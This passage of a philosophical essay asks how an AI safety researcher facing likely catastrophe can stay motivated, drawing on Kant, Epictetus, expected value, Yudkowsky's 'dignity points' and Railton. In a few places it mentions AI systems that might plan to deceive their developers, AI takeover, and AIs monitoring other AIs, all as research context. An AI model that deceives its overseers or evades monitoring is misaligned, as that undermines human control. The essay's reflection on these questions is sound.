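But hope need not mean optimism. Chignell argues elsewhere that Kant began as more of an optimist and had moved by 1794 towards "hopeful pessimism" at best. Ebels-Duggan (2015), in *The Right, the Good, and the Threat of Despair*, thinks that hoping in God lets a Kantian acknowledge that results matter without making her duty depend on them.

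### Hope without God

Chignell, in *Inefficacy, Despair, and Difference-Making* (2022), asks whether anything secular could protect a person's resolve in the same way. His example is a woman named Hope, who thinks it wrong to buy factory-farmed chicken. Suppliers order chickens in large batches and allow for waste at every stage, so skipping one sandwich almost certainly changes nothing. Her choice would matter only if her order would have triggered a new batch of, say, 5,000 birds. Hope believes she should abstain regardless, but her colleagues have taken her to a bar on chicken-wing night, and abstaining feels pointless.

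On Chignell's view, a hopeful person and a despairing person can want the same thing and give it the same odds. The despairing person dwells on how unlikely the outcome is, while the hopeful person focuses on the fact that it could happen. The researcher could therefore move from despair to hope without changing her 5% estimate. She also wouldn't need God to make survival possible, since she can already describe research results and laws that might bring it about.

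*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* warned against taking comfort in the thought that there is still a chance. Chignell's proposal mostly escapes that warning, because Hope uses the thought to keep to her boycott without pretending that the odds are good. He admits that this is hard and gets harder as the odds get worse. Unlike Hope, a researcher who dwells on the one future in which her work saves everyone may also begin to choose projects as if that future were likely.

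Chignell suggests that people who can't keep their attention on such a small chance could treat their own choice as evidence about what others will choose. If Hope resists despite her weak willpower, then many other people with the same reasons can probably resist too, and together they could reduce the suffering. She can't claim to cause their choices, since she has few Twitter followers. But nobody has clear evidence about whether their choices will match hers, so he thinks she may commit herself, in Kant's way, to the idea that they will. She has to abstain to get the evidence, because seeing the reasons for abstaining isn't enough.

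This helps the researcher less. Her field is small enough for her to check whether her colleagues are staying, and if half of them have left since the spring, she can't commit herself to the idea that they will persist. Another objection is that if her colleagues would carry on whether or not she did, her staying is encouraging evidence about them but adds nothing to humanity's chances. Chignell accepts that Hope's choice makes no causal difference here. He links his proposal to evidential decision theory, which holds that people should choose the act that gives them the best evidence of a good outcome, even if the act doesn't cause it. Critics of that theory say it implies that a man should avoid his doctor because a visit is evidence of illness.

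Chignell also assumes that Hope already has a duty to abstain. The argument is meant to protect her resolve, and it can't show that the duty exists. Whether the researcher has a duty to try depends on what kind of duty it would be.

### What a safety researcher owes

The passer-by at the vault has a duty to aid that leaves her little choice, because there is one child, one keypad and nobody else nearby. Thousands of people could help reduce the danger from AI, whether by doing research, voting, giving money or looking after a researcher's children. They could also help other people, such as those dying of malaria. Kant thought the duty to help others leaves us some latitude about whom to help and how much. A duty to aid will therefore rarely require anyone to do safety research in particular. The exception is a person in a special position, such as a researcher who alone knows how to repair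 a monitoring system that goes into use tomorrow. She has a duty to stay and work on it this afternoon.

The duty not to contribute to harm forbids some work but doesn't require any. An engineer who thinks that a project could kill everyone can satisfy it by refusing to work on the project, whether she then takes up safety research or gardening. The duty applies however unlikely she is to stop the project. Each of the 1,000 engineers can say that the work would go ahead without her, but Chignell lists several grounds on which someone might still have to keep out of a wrongful activity, including complicity and the fact that people can jointly cause a bad outcome even if none of them individually makes the difference. The duty can also count against safety work, for example if a researcher's results mainly help a company win approval for a system that she considers deadly, though it is harder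 to say when that becomes a reason to leave.

A ship's lookout who sees ice has to ring the bell, even if she suspects that the ship is going too fast to turn. People who know of a danger that others have missed have a similar duty to warn those who could act. The researcher can do this by publishing what she has found and saying how sure she is, which includes admitting that her 5% is partly a guess. This takes honesty and sometimes courage, but not a whole career. Once those who could act have understood the warning, repeating it is an attempt to persuade them. Some safety research may still be necessary, because somebody has to find out whether the danger exists.

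Only the duties of a role require safety research as such. The Stoics had a theory of role duties. In *How we may discover the duties of life from names*, a chapter of the *Discourses*, Epictetus tells his listener to consider who he is. He is a human being and a citizen of the world, who should "deliberate about nothing as if he were detached from the community". He is also a son, a brother, perhaps a senator, and either young or old, and each of these names "marks out the proper duties". Epictetus says that a man who becomes his brother's enemy has forgotten that he is a brother, just as a smith who misuses his hammer has forgotten that he is a smith.

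These duties don't lapse when other people behave badly. In the *Handbook*, Epictetus says that a son must care for a bad father, because nature entitled him only to a father, not to a good one. He also says that someone wronged by a brother should attend to his own conduct, not his brother's. A safety researcher could think about her job in the same way. Her colleagues rely on her, so she should do the research carefully and report her results even when her employer won't like them. Neither a bad manager nor a low chance of success excuses sloppy work. But she chose her job and can resign from it, unlike her place in a family, and someone who never took such a job has no duty of this kind.

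Epictetus's account also has a disturbing side, because his good son obeys his father in everything and submits even to being hit. An engineer who treated her company like that would build whatever it told her to build. Epictetus partly guards against this by listing the human being and the citizen of the world before the son, and by saying that the whole is superior to the part. A role within a company therefore can't entitle anyone to endanger the world.

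Kant doesn't think people choose their duties, so he has an answer to Leahy's complaint that Roon's talk of duty could justify anything. On Kant's view, as Chignell puts it, something is a good reason for me to act only if it is also a good reason for everyone in similar circumstances. "I will do my job and leave the outcome to others" fails this test, because if everybody at a company reasoned that way, nobody there would look after the outcome.

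The researcher who wants to live by the sea has more freedom than either Roon's or Harry's remark suggests. She may go once she has handed over the work her colleagues were relying on and shared what she knows with the people who could act on it. She must not pay for the house by consulting for the company that frightens her. She would still have a duty to help other people after moving, though not necessarily through safety research.

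## The consequentialist answer: small chances, log odds and "dignity"

If the researcher moves to the sea, she may break no duty, but by her own estimate she gives up a one in 100,000 chance of saving everyone. For a consequentialist, that chance amounts to 80,000 lives in expectation, which is reason enough to stay at her desk. This holds however she feels about the work, and whether or not she sees herself as a Stoic archer or a ship's lookout.

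### The case for a long shot

*EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World*, a short post, makes this case and credits the idea to Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety. ("EU" stands for expected utility, which here means the same as expected value.) The post argues that even if humanity is probably doomed, trying hard to save it is still worth about one planetary civilisation in expectation, though no longer a cosmic one. It gives no figures, but the researcher's figures show how this could be true. If the survivors went on to settle 100,000 planets, her one chance in 100,000 would be worth one inhabited planet. Someone who doubts that people will ever settle other planets can rely on the 80,000 lives instead.

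The post also compares worrying about a fixed amount of doom to worrying about sunk costs, which no later decision can recover. Someone who has just become much more pessimistic should feel the blow and then go back to choosing whatever has the highest expected value. In 94,999 of the researcher's possible futures everyone dies whichever job she takes, so those futures give her no reason to prefer one job to another.

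Many people will still object that she'll almost certainly save nobody. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this objection in *On expected utility, part 2*. He considers a choice between saving one life for certain and taking a 1% chance of saving 1,000, and gives three arguments for the 1% chance.

One argument is that a small probability can be broken into a series of larger ones. Suppose you would be equally happy to save one person for certain or to toss a coin and save two people on heads. If you feel the same about each further doubling, then seven tosses give you one chance in 128 of saving 128 people, which is as good to you as saving one for certain. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 is better, because it is more likely and saves more people. Ten more tosses give one chance in 131,072 of saving 131,072 people. The researcher has a better chance than that of saving far more people,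 so by the same reasoning the researcher's gamble is better than saving one person for certain.

Another argument uses an urn with 100 numbered balls. The gamble saves 1,000 people if someone draws ball 1. It would be just as good to save one of them, Bob, on ball 2 instead, since that ball is equally likely. We can move the others in the same way until every ball saves ten people, and saving ten people for certain is clearly better than saving one. With 100,000 balls and 8 billion people, the same reasoning makes the researcher's career just as good as saving 80,000 lives for certain. But Carlsmith points out that lives suit these arguments because the value of saving one person plausibly doesn't depend on who else survives. This isn't true of extinction, since there can be later generations only if enough people survive to have children. The argument therefore applies to the value of the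 people alive now, but not to the value of humanity's future.

Carlsmith's last argument asks what the people in danger would want. If 1,000 people are drowning, rescuing one at random gives each a 0.1% chance of living. The gamble gives each a 1% chance, so they would all choose it. The researcher's career gives everyone on Earth an extra chance of one in 100,000. If she instead became a doctor and saved 40 people chosen at random worldwide, everyone's chance would rise by one in 200 million. A real doctor's patients aren't a random sample, and those 40 would rather she went into medicine. Carlsmith thinks it shouldn't matter whether we know who they are, though he defends this only briefly.

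### Chances that are too small

The coin argument also applies to chances smaller than one in 131,072. Carlsmith admits that if every good outcome is worth risking on a coin toss for some better one, then a person should give up any good outcome for a tiny chance of a better one. Philosophers call this fanaticism. The researcher would have to abandon AI safety if a stranger offered her one chance in a trillion of saving enough lives. Carlsmith calls this a red flag, and it is one reason he is interested in theories that limit how good an outcome can be.

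Yudkowsky has long rejected this kind of reasoning, but he thinks safety research is different. In a large joint effort, each person's share of the chance of success is bound to be small, which isn't suspicious if the effort as a whole has a reasonable chance. The reasoning becomes suspicious when the whole effort has only a tiny chance and its supporters point to the size of the prize to end the discussion. The researcher's 5% is low, but not low enough to raise that suspicion.

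Yudkowsky's estimates in 2022 were much lower than hers, and one reader told him they might have given up alignment research if they thought the chances were that small. The reader would not accept a year of torture to make a good future more likely by an astronomically small amount. Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agreed that some chances are too small to be worth the effort. But he said a one in 100 chance would be far too high for humanity to give up and spend its last years on sudoku and Netflix. He thought giving up appeals to people because they can't feel how much larger these stakes are than the ones they usually weigh.

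A more practical difficulty is that the researcher's work could also do harm. Suppose it has three chances in 100,000 of preventing the catastrophe and two in 100,000 of causing it, perhaps by making a dangerous system look safe enough to release. The difference is still one in 100,000, but a slight error in either figure could mean she does more harm than good. Nobody can estimate such chances that precisely. Before relying on the calculation, she needs some other reason to think her work helps, such as evidence that her methods catch problems that companies then fix.

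### When doubling the chances feels like nothing

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published the post that proposed "death with dignity". He had concluded that nobody had a workable method for aligning a superintelligence or would find one in time. He accepted the reasoning about expected value but thought it would no longer move people, since doubling humanity's chances would only take them "from 0% to 0%". For example, doubling a 0.01% chance of survival saves 800,000 lives in expectation, but few people can feel the difference because 0.01% and 0.02% both round to zero.

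*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a summary by a sympathetic reader, describes how people who see no decent chance of success often do nothing, when they should do whatever has the best chance. They lie in bed depressed, or spend their technology salaries on short-term pleasures. The writer says it would be ideal to change this part of human psychology, but that the historical record suggests this is very hard. Believing the odds are better than they are would also get people out of bed, but one false belief leads to others, and people who hold it will start to make poor predictions and silly decisions.

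Yudkowsky instead proposed that people aim, at least emotionally, to help humanity die with slightly more dignity than it otherwise would. One of his examples was Chris Olah, who studies what goes on inside neural networks. Yudkowsky expected that this work would at best let somebody warn an AI company's managers that their system might be planning to deceive them, and that the managers would find reasons to carry on. He still thought dying after a warning would be more dignified than dying without one. He was sad that humanity seemed likely to fail, but he didn't regret his own institute's attempt to solve alignment, because until someone tried seriously, nobody could rule out that a serious attempt would be enough.

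### Counting dignity points

Yudkowsky measures dignity by humanity's log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction, so a 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99. If *p* is the chance of survival, the log odds in base 2 are

log₂(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

Doubling the odds adds one to this number, which is one bit of dignity. Starting from a 1% chance, one bit raises the odds from 1:99 to 2:99, which is a chance of 2 in 101, or about 2%. Starting from 50%, it raises the odds from 1:1 to 2:1, or about 67%. The last column of this table shows the gain in probability multiplied by 8 billion people.

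| Chance of survival before | Chance after one more bit | Gain in percentage points | Lives saved in expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.01 | 800,000 |
| 1% | 1.98% | 0.98 | 78 million |
| 5% | 9.5% | 4.5 | 362 million |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 | 1.33 billion |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 | 379 million |

Yudkowsky calls the pattern in the table the "logistic success curve". Plotting the chance of survival against the log odds gives an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. A person near the bottom can double the odds several times and see almost no change in the percentage. But each doubling adds one bit to the log odds, and it takes about 6.6 bits to get from 1% to 50%.

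By this measure, the researcher's career, which raises the chance from 5% to 5.001%, is worth about 0.0003 bits, so one bit would take some 3,300 careers like hers. If the chance started at only 0.01%, the same increase of one in 100,000 would raise the odds by a tenth, which is 0.14 bits. She would save 80,000 lives in expectation in both cases, but she would earn about 450 times as many dignity points in the second. Dignity points would therefore be a bad way to compare AI safety with another cause, such as preventing malaria. But they make a contribution look large just when the percentages make it look negligible, which is what a discouraged pessimist needs. If she is choosing between two safety projects and knows how much each would raise the chance of survival, the points and the percentages will always favour the same one.

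### Hoping for dignity without lying about the odds

Yudkowsky recommends putting one's emotions into dignity because, unlike survival, it is "something you can actually obtain". He adds that anyone who earns humanity even one dignity point will die with 100 points of their own, inviting readers to take pride in small contributions. He admits that enough bits of dignity would amount to survival, and that a better-prepared humanity could make more of any unexpected luck. But he tells readers not to get their hopes up. He says people who are fundamentally wrong about rocketry usually find that the rocket explodes even earlier than they expected, not that it goes where they wanted on half the fuel.

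Yudkowsky also tells readers not to pretend that the odds are better than they are. Someone might assume that her plan will work because everyone will die if it doesn't. He objects that nobody stops at one such assumption. Suppose she assumes that her method works, that the leading company adopts it and that its rivals agree to wait, and that each has a 10% chance given the ones before. She is now planning for a future with one chance in 1,000, although each assumption seemed reasonable when she made it. If things turn out better than expected, he thinks, it will probably be in a way nobody predicted, and the people who benefit will be those who kept paying attention to the real situation. He uses similar reasoning against lying to others and against unethical shortcuts.

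Yudkowsky says that accepting death without regret would do nothing for the log odds, although the phrase "dying with dignity" might suggest a patient who has accepted death and stopped treatment. "My utility function isn't up for grabs," he writes. A utility function describes how much someone values each possible outcome, so he means that he won't stop valuing humanity's survival to feel better about losing it. Epictetus would have told him that extinction is not an evil, and Yudkowsky would have rejected that as firmly as Nussbaum does.

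He allowed himself some rest. He said he had fought hardest when survival seemed about 50% likely, had partly burned himself out, and was now trying a little less hard. This makes sense in terms of expected value, because a one-bit gain in log odds saves 17 times as many lives in expectation at 50% as at 1%. But he also said he had already earned a lot of dignity and could be kind to himself. This second reason isn't based on expected value, since people still in danger matter just as much however hard he worked in the past.

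### What was a joke

Because the post appeared on April Fools' Day, many readers weren't sure how seriously to take it. Its last answers added to the confusion. When an imagined reader asks whether it is all a joke, Yudkowsky says "of course", then tells the reader to decide by working out what is true.

Bensinger replied with a clarification that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, another leader of the institute, had read and endorsed. He said that only the title and the answer about April Fools' Day were jokes. The title announced "death with dignity" as the institute's new strategy, but he pointed out that neither a high estimate of the chance of doom nor a way of motivating oneself is a strategy. He said the rest of the post honestly described Yudkowsky's views and a way of thinking that Yudkowsky had found motivating, although "0%" was a figure of speech. He added that the institute hadn't given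 up and didn't require its researchers to think this way.

Not all of Yudkowsky's colleagues shared his pessimism. Bensinger had surveyed them a year earlier, and the five who replied put the risk at between 66% and 98%. The most hopeful therefore gave survival a 34% chance, which one more bit would raise to about 51%. Someone who can see a possible gain of 17 percentage points hardly needs to measure progress in log odds to stay motivated.

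### Playing to one's outs

Jeffrey Ladish accepted Yudkowsky's strategy but found the phrase depressing. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), he takes an alternative from the card game Magic: The Gathering. An "out" is a card that could still win the game for a losing player. A good player who is far behind works out which cards could save her and plays as if she will draw one of them, rather than trying to lose by less.

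Suppose she has 40 cards left in her deck, two of which would win her the game, and her opponent will certainly win next turn if she draws neither. Her chance of winning is 5%, like the researcher's. She should prepare for those two cards even if this leaves her defenceless, because with the other 38 she loses whatever she does. She plans for an unlikely future without deceiving herself about how unlikely it is.

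Ladish thinks this picture keeps the honesty of Yudkowsky's version and leaves room for hope, which helps him get up in the morning. He also worried about the effect of Yudkowsky's constant criticism. A leading alignment researcher had told him that hearing every plan would fail had damaged their motivation.

The main criticism in the replies was that a Magic player knows what is in her deck, whereas nobody knows all of humanity's outs. The player can ignore the other 38 cards because she loses if she draws any of them. A researcher who bets everything on one plan may be wrecking ways to survive that she hasn't thought of. For example, she might think that only a reckless campaign to sabotage an AI company can buy enough time. If the company would have agreed to a pause in six months, the campaign could destroy an out she didn't know about. The critic added that it is much easier to find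 a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, so the harm done by a few people who drew the wrong lesson could outweigh the good done by many others. Another commenter imagined 100 people, each playing to different outs and getting in one another's way.

Ladish replied that he already discouraged betting on one unlikely scheme, and that a person without an out should spend her time looking for one. He knew of none himself. This makes his advice safer but weakens the comparison with Magic, since Yudkowsky had recommended much the same thing, searching for unknown solutions and trying not to ruin anyone else's. A defender of dignity points argued that the points are more useful at this stage, because a person choosing between two plans that both seem to leave survival at 0% may still be able to see that one is more dignified.

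### "Tantamount to giving up"

A commenter called AI_WAIFU wrote that, whatever the odds, aiming to help humanity die with dignity is emotionally "tantamount to giving up". They wanted a wonderful future and didn't think they would fight nearly as hard for dignity. They also expected Yudkowsky's attitude to push people towards useless despair. If humanity did survive, they didn't want to look back on a time when dignity had become their goal.

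The definition of dignity points only partly answers this. Giving up earns no points, so AI_WAIFU's determination to make a careful plan and get to work would count as highly dignified. But AI_WAIFU was describing how the goal feels, and someone who needs to imagine winning won't get that from a definition. Other readers suggested keeping the measure but renaming it, for example to "heroism".

Another commenter compared AI_WAIFU's attitude to someone deciding early in life to build a time machine. As the evidence against time travel mounts, he can't bring himself to lower his ambitions, so he makes plans that would be sensible only if time travel were possible, when he might do better to build a flying car. The comparison fits someone who can't admit that the odds are bad, but AI_WAIFU hadn't disputed the odds. Safety researchers also have no lesser goal, comparable to the flying car, to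 settle for if they give up on survival.

Bensinger liked both Yudkowsky's post and AI_WAIFU's reply. He thought Yudkowsky was guarding against losing touch with reality and AI_WAIFU against losing motivation, and he advised people to try different attitudes and keep whichever worked for them. This is reasonable advice about motives, but for a consequentialist an attitude works if it leads a person to do more good, and the person may notice only that she feels better.

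### How much dignity success requires

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, disagreed with Yudkowsky about the odds. In 2023 he argued that humanity had a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety hardly grew and made no surprising discoveries. He wrote that most successful human ventures look like "dumpster fires" from close up. Flawed precautions can still work, just as a bed net with holes in it may still keep someone from catching malaria.

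One way this could happen, he suggested, is that the first AI systems with roughly human abilities might turn out to be easy to align, perhaps with simple checks such as training some AIs to find faults in others. People could then use many of these systems to do safety research, monitor other AIs, or produce evidence of danger strong enough to persuade governments to act. He admitted that many readers would find this vague and wishful. The scenario also relied partly on how companies trained their models at the time, which was mostly to imitate human text, with little reward for results. He guessed that companies would move towards rewarding results and that this would make things worse. They have since moved a long way in that direction.

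Karnofsky didn't want his argument to make anyone relax. If he was right, humanity was not at the bottom of the curve, and ordinary efforts were worth much more than Yudkowsky thought. At 10%, one extra bit raises the chance of survival to about 18%, a gain more than eight times as large as at 1%. The disagreement also affects what people should work on. Someone who thinks only a miracle can help will try to gain time and support brilliant people with strange ideas. Karnofsky thought many duller things could help too, such as computer security, technical standards and a good reputation with regulators. He suspected that some people liked the search for a miracle because they disliked that kind of work.

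Christiano's more recent estimate of 50%, for development at full speed, is near the steepest part of the curve. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano wants developers to pause progress on the algorithms behind the most advanced AI until security and alignment have caught up. Suppose the researcher's career improves humanity's odds by the same factor wherever they start. If she used Christiano's 50% in place of her own 5%, her expected contribution would rise from 80,000 lives to about 420,000. A pessimist who learns that things are better than she thought may therefore have more reason to work hard, at least until survival becomes very likely.

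### Dignity and the Stoic archer

A person who works for dignity resembles the Stoic archer. Both recognize that they may fail, so they choose a goal that depends more on their own conduct. But the archer reaches his goal by shooting well, wherever the arrow lands, whereas dignity points are defined in terms of humanity's chance of survival.

Dignity is therefore not fully up to the researcher in Epictetus's sense. Suppose she chooses the best project she can find and does it faultlessly, but her employer cancels it and deletes the results. She has succeeded completely by the archer's standard, but she has earned almost no dignity points, because humanity's chance of survival is about what it would have been without her. A person who hopes for dignity will be disappointed less often than one who hopes for survival, but Yudkowsky can't promise that she will never be disappointed, as Epictetus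 promised people who desire only what is up to them.

But the points give her better guidance. If her methods for detecting hidden reasoning turn out to be useless, she might still tell herself that she is aiming well, but she couldn't claim to be earning points.

If a catastrophe had begun and nobody could stop it, no action would change the odds, so nobody could earn any more dignity in Yudkowsky's technical sense. A Stoic could still be brave and just during those hours. Yudkowsky discusses them too, but there he relies on the ordinary meaning of "dignity". He writes that if we are all going to die anyway, he may as well speak plainly before then. That thought is attractive whether or not plain speaking affects the odds.

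### What Yudkowsky has written since

In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (December 2025), Yudkowsky described how he copes with still expecting the world to end, though he doubted that his methods would work for many other people. One is a writer's dislike of clichés. He thinks a character who goes mad as the world ends is too obvious to be worth writing, or being. Another is to remember that the end of the world is not about him. He scorns people who make their own guilt or distress the centre of the story, such as the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who told President Truman of his remorse over the atomic bomb.

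His remaining method is to decide to stay sane. He compares this to getting out of bed by picturing himself doing so and letting the picture turn into movement. The picture feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan, so he isn't deceiving himself about what he is likely to do. He also avoids telling himself that it would be natural to break down under stress, because people often do what they expect to do. He allows that some problems, such as a shortage of a brain chemical, may need medicine instead.

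One commenter replied that the hard part is knowing what a sane response would be, especially for people who find meaning in the mark they leave on a world that outlasts them. Yudkowsky offered a "base plan" of staying still and dying quietly, and told the commenter to replace it with any better plan that came to mind. That plan scores no dignity points, and the essay doesn't mention the points. His advice that the story is not about oneself also fits poorly with the 100 personal points he had awarded in 2022, since a researcher who kept a tally of her own dignity would be making the end of the world partly about herself.

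Yudkowsky has also become more willing to ask the public for help. In 2022 he wrote that nobody would listen in the end, and that if the most careful companies held back, another would destroy the world perhaps a year later. By 2025 he was writing with Bensinger and colleagues that governments could still avert the catastrophe. He and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. It became an instant bestseller, and a member of Congress held up a copy in the chamber. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) gave away 1,000 electronic copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting" and told readers that "we need all hands on deck".

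## Do these framings serve the consequentialist aim or replace it?

Yudkowsky, Ladish and *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* all treat humanity's survival as the goal. They recommend dignity, playing to one's outs and virtue as framings, meaning ways for a person to describe her aim to herself so that she keeps acting well. A framing serves the consequentialist aim if she still chooses her actions by whether they make survival more likely, and replaces it if she chooses them by whether they fit the framing. She may find it hard to tell which she is doing, because on most days both would lead her to do the same work.

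### Why a consequentialist may want other motives

A consequentialist may have reason to act from motives other than concern for results, as Parfit (1984) explains in *Reasons and Persons*. He calls people "pure do-gooders" if they are always disposed to do whatever they think will make the outcome best. He thinks a world full of them would probably be worse than a world of people with certain other motives. Most happiness comes from acting on strong desires, such as love for particular people and the wish to work well, and pure do-gooders would seldom act on these. They would also deceive themselves. Someone who wants another person dead can easily come to believe that the death would be for the best, so it is better if people are strongly disposed not to kill even when they believe this.

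A consequentialist judges everything by its results, including motives. If being a pure do-gooder has bad results, she should try not to be one. Parfit concludes that consequentialism does not fail in its own terms.

The best motives can still lead to wrong acts. Parfit imagines a mother, Clare, who gives her child some benefit when she could have given a stranger a much greater one. She acts wrongly by her own consequentialist theory. But it would be wrong for her to rid herself of her love for the child, because that love belongs to one of the best sets of motives she could have. Parfit calls her act "blameless wrongdoing". A researcher's devotion to her team might be similar if it keeps her working on AI safety for 20 years but once or twice keeps her on a project a month too long.

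Parfit's point about happiness gives the researcher only limited support, because it concerns what would happen if everybody became a pure do-gooder. He notes that most people won't, so the outcome may be better if a few do, even if they lose most of what makes their lives happy. One person's contentment matters very little compared with 80,000 expected lives. A researcher who wants to justify a comforting framing on consequentialist grounds therefore has to show that it improves her work, or at least stops her from giving up.

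Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, describes how a framing could serve an aim by drawing attention away from it. A tennis player is so obsessed with winning that he plays badly. A professional advises him to devote himself to the game and think less about his performance. He follows the advice, plays better and comes to enjoy tennis for its own sake. He hasn't deceived himself, since he knows he still wants to win. He would have dropped the new attitude if his game hadn't improved.

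Railton distinguishes subjective consequentialism, the view that a person should try to work out at every choice which act would do the most good, from objective consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one that does the most good, however she arrives at it. A tightrope walker may have excellent reasons to concentrate, but he will fall if he goes over them on the rope. Railton's "sophisticated consequentialist" is committed to living by the objective standard and uses whatever ways of thinking help her meet it. Railton states that standard in terms of actual results but says that his argument would also work with expected ones. The researcher needs the expected-results version, since her work will almost certainly make no actual difference to whether humanity survives.

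Railton's main example is Juan, who looks after his wife, Linda, because he loves her. When a friend asks about all the needier people he could help instead, Juan answers that close relationships are among the best things in the world, and that the people who keep improving it are usually those who can fit the work into a life that doesn't make them miserable. He doesn't think about the general good when he makes Linda's breakfast, but he would try to live differently if he came to think his life was morally indefensible. Railton calls this a counterfactual condition because it concerns what Juan would do if the facts were different.

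Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, object that Railton has misplaced the problem. They argue that relationships differ partly in the conditions that govern them, so warm motives are not enough to make Juan's marriage what it should be. His wife, Linda, might reasonably mind that he would reconsider if the marriage stopped being good for the world. However strong this objection is for marriage, it has little force for safety research, because nobody whose life is at risk should want a researcher to be unconditionally devoted to her own method.

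A consequentialist might also manage without a separate framing. *The Alienation Objection*, a textbook discussion of the same problem, contrasts Railton's strategy with "subsumption", the view that direct concern for particular people can itself be part of a utilitarian's motivation. The researcher wants her daughter, her neighbours and the people on the morning bus to live, and the 8 billion lives in her calculation are those of people like them. If she finds the total too abstract to move her, she could think about some of the people in it without changing her aim.

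### Virtues for problems that nobody can solve alone

Jamieson (2007), in *When Utilitarians Should Be Virtue Theorists*, gives utilitarians a reason to cultivate virtues that has more to do with other people's conduct than with their own morale. He calls utilitarianism a "universal emulator", meaning that utilitarians should adopt any way of thinking, even Aristotle's, when that leads to the best outcome. His example is environmental damage, which vast numbers of people cause together. He thinks the best results in such cases come from "uncoupling my behavior from that of others", and that virtues make this possible because they lead people to act without calculating.

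The dangerous project has 1,000 engineers and needs 600 of them. If each engineer calculates that her own resignation would change nothing, they all stay. But if 401 of them are firmly committed to not building things that might kill everyone, and act on that without first checking what the others are doing, the project stops. A utilitarian who knew this in advance would want engineers to have that commitment.

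She would not want them to uncouple everything from what others do. If four good teams are already working on detecting hidden reasoning, a fifth researcher should probably choose something else, and she can't know this without checking what others are doing. Jamieson says that exercising virtue does not exclude deliberation. He also acknowledges James Griffin's point that somebody apparently has to calculate which traits promote good results to know which to call virtues. More recently, *Virtues for real world utilitarians* proposes that utilitarians should largely adopt the ordinary virtues and add six less common ones. This too depends on an estimate of what people with such virtues would achieve.

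### Putting success in the background

Nate Soares, in an essay series about staying motivated without guilt, recommends occasionally spending a few weeks without the word "try" (*There is no try*). Instead of saying that she is trying to solve a mathematics problem, someone might say that she is pursuing a promising line of inquiry, has two more to pursue if it leads nowhere, and will ask for help if all three fail. Soares thinks this puts success in the background, where it is less distracting.

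This is useful to someone who expects to fail, because she can truthfully describe her next three steps without mentioning the 5%. Her description also includes what she will do if a step doesn't work, so she is closer to Railton's tennis player than to someone who has decided not to look at the score.

Suppose the researcher goes further and learns, perhaps by meditating, to stop wishing the prospect away. She is no longer frantic, but she still believes that everyone will probably die, and she still chooses the work she thinks will contribute most to preventing it. This is consistent, because a person can reason about an outcome without being distressed by it. People also concentrate hard on video games that nobody can win, in which enemies keep coming until they overwhelm the player.

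The games also show how such calm could go wrong. A player who can't win can still enjoy lasting longer than last time. A researcher who believed that nothing she did could affect the odds, but kept working peacefully, would be like that player. She would earn no dignity points, since Yudkowsky awards them for raising the odds and not for effort. A researcher who thinks she has some chance of helping needs to keep looking for ways to do so, however calm she is.

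### "Trying to try"

Yudkowsky made the best argument that these framings replace the consequentialist aim 14 years before he proposed dignity. *Trying to Try* (Yudkowsky, 2008) starts from Yoda's advice in *Star Wars* to do or not do, because "there is no try". Yudkowsky had once thought this stupid, since no plan is certain to succeed, but he later came to see it as a warning about what people aim at.

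Yudkowsky distinguishes aiming to flip a switch from aiming to *try* to flip it. Someone with the first aim looks for a plan that ends with the switch flipped. Taken literally, the second aim requires only a plan that *might* flip it, so a person achieves it as soon as she has such a plan. He grants that the two aims should be equivalent for an AI that can modify itself, because it would keep improving its plan. But people are easily satisfied, and he thinks someone who wants only to have done her best can persuade herself that she has after very little work.

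Yudkowsky gives the example of a person who wants to try to make a million dollars. She has one dollar left after lunch, so she buys a lottery ticket and congratulates herself on using 100% of her available resources. She could think of a worse plan to prove that this one was the best. If she had wanted the million itself, she would have asked what it would take to get it, and the answer might have been three times her life savings. He advises wanting the result itself, "without consolation prizes just for trying".

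The researcher could fall into the same trap with the Stoic archer's standard of doing everything in his power to hit the target. The standard is demanding as long as he wants to hit the target. If he wants only to have done everything in his power, he may start to take a narrower view of what that includes. A researcher who could have learned a new field or asked a hostile official for a meeting might then convince himself that neither was possible that year.

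Stuart Armstrong replied to the essay that half-hearted trying is often sensible. He had failed to become a historian before succeeding at mathematics, and it would have been dumb to put every possible effort into history. He is right about careers in which one can fail and move on, but the researcher's cause doesn't allow that. Nick Tarleton objected that saying "I will do X" feels dishonest to someone who doesn't expect to manage it. He later agreed with another reader that "going to" can express either a prediction or an intention. The researcher can't honestly predict that she will help to save humanity, but she can intend to, much as Brennan's Stoic can want to be healthy without expecting to be.

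Yudkowsky and Soares both want people to drop the word "try", but for opposite reasons. Yudkowsky thinks it lets people lose sight of success, while Soares thinks it keeps them focused on success when they should be working. Yudkowsky's advice is probably more useful to a complacent researcher, and Soares's to one who can't get started.

### Changing the goal

*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* describes Yudkowsky's proposal as a change in a person's goal, from humanity surviving the century to raising the log odds of that survival through their own actions. The old goal is either achieved or not, whereas the new one can be achieved by degrees. The summary compares this change to trying to try, and warns that the best plan for the new goal may not be the best plan for the old one. The new goal is still supposed to be safer than persuading oneself that the odds are good.

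A commenter defended the idea by comparing it to soldiers in a battle they will almost certainly lose, who resolve to fight to their last breath without believing in a miracle. The comparison describes the psychology fairly, but it also illustrates the warning. If an army's best hope is to retreat and fight next spring, soldiers determined to fight to the last breath have the wrong goal.

A researcher earns dignity points by raising humanity's chance of survival, so they are harder to earn than the satisfaction of having tried. But she decides for herself whether she has earned them. Nobody can observe that chance, so a researcher who wants to feel that she has raised it can usually find an estimate that supports this.

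### The inner citadel and the sour grapes

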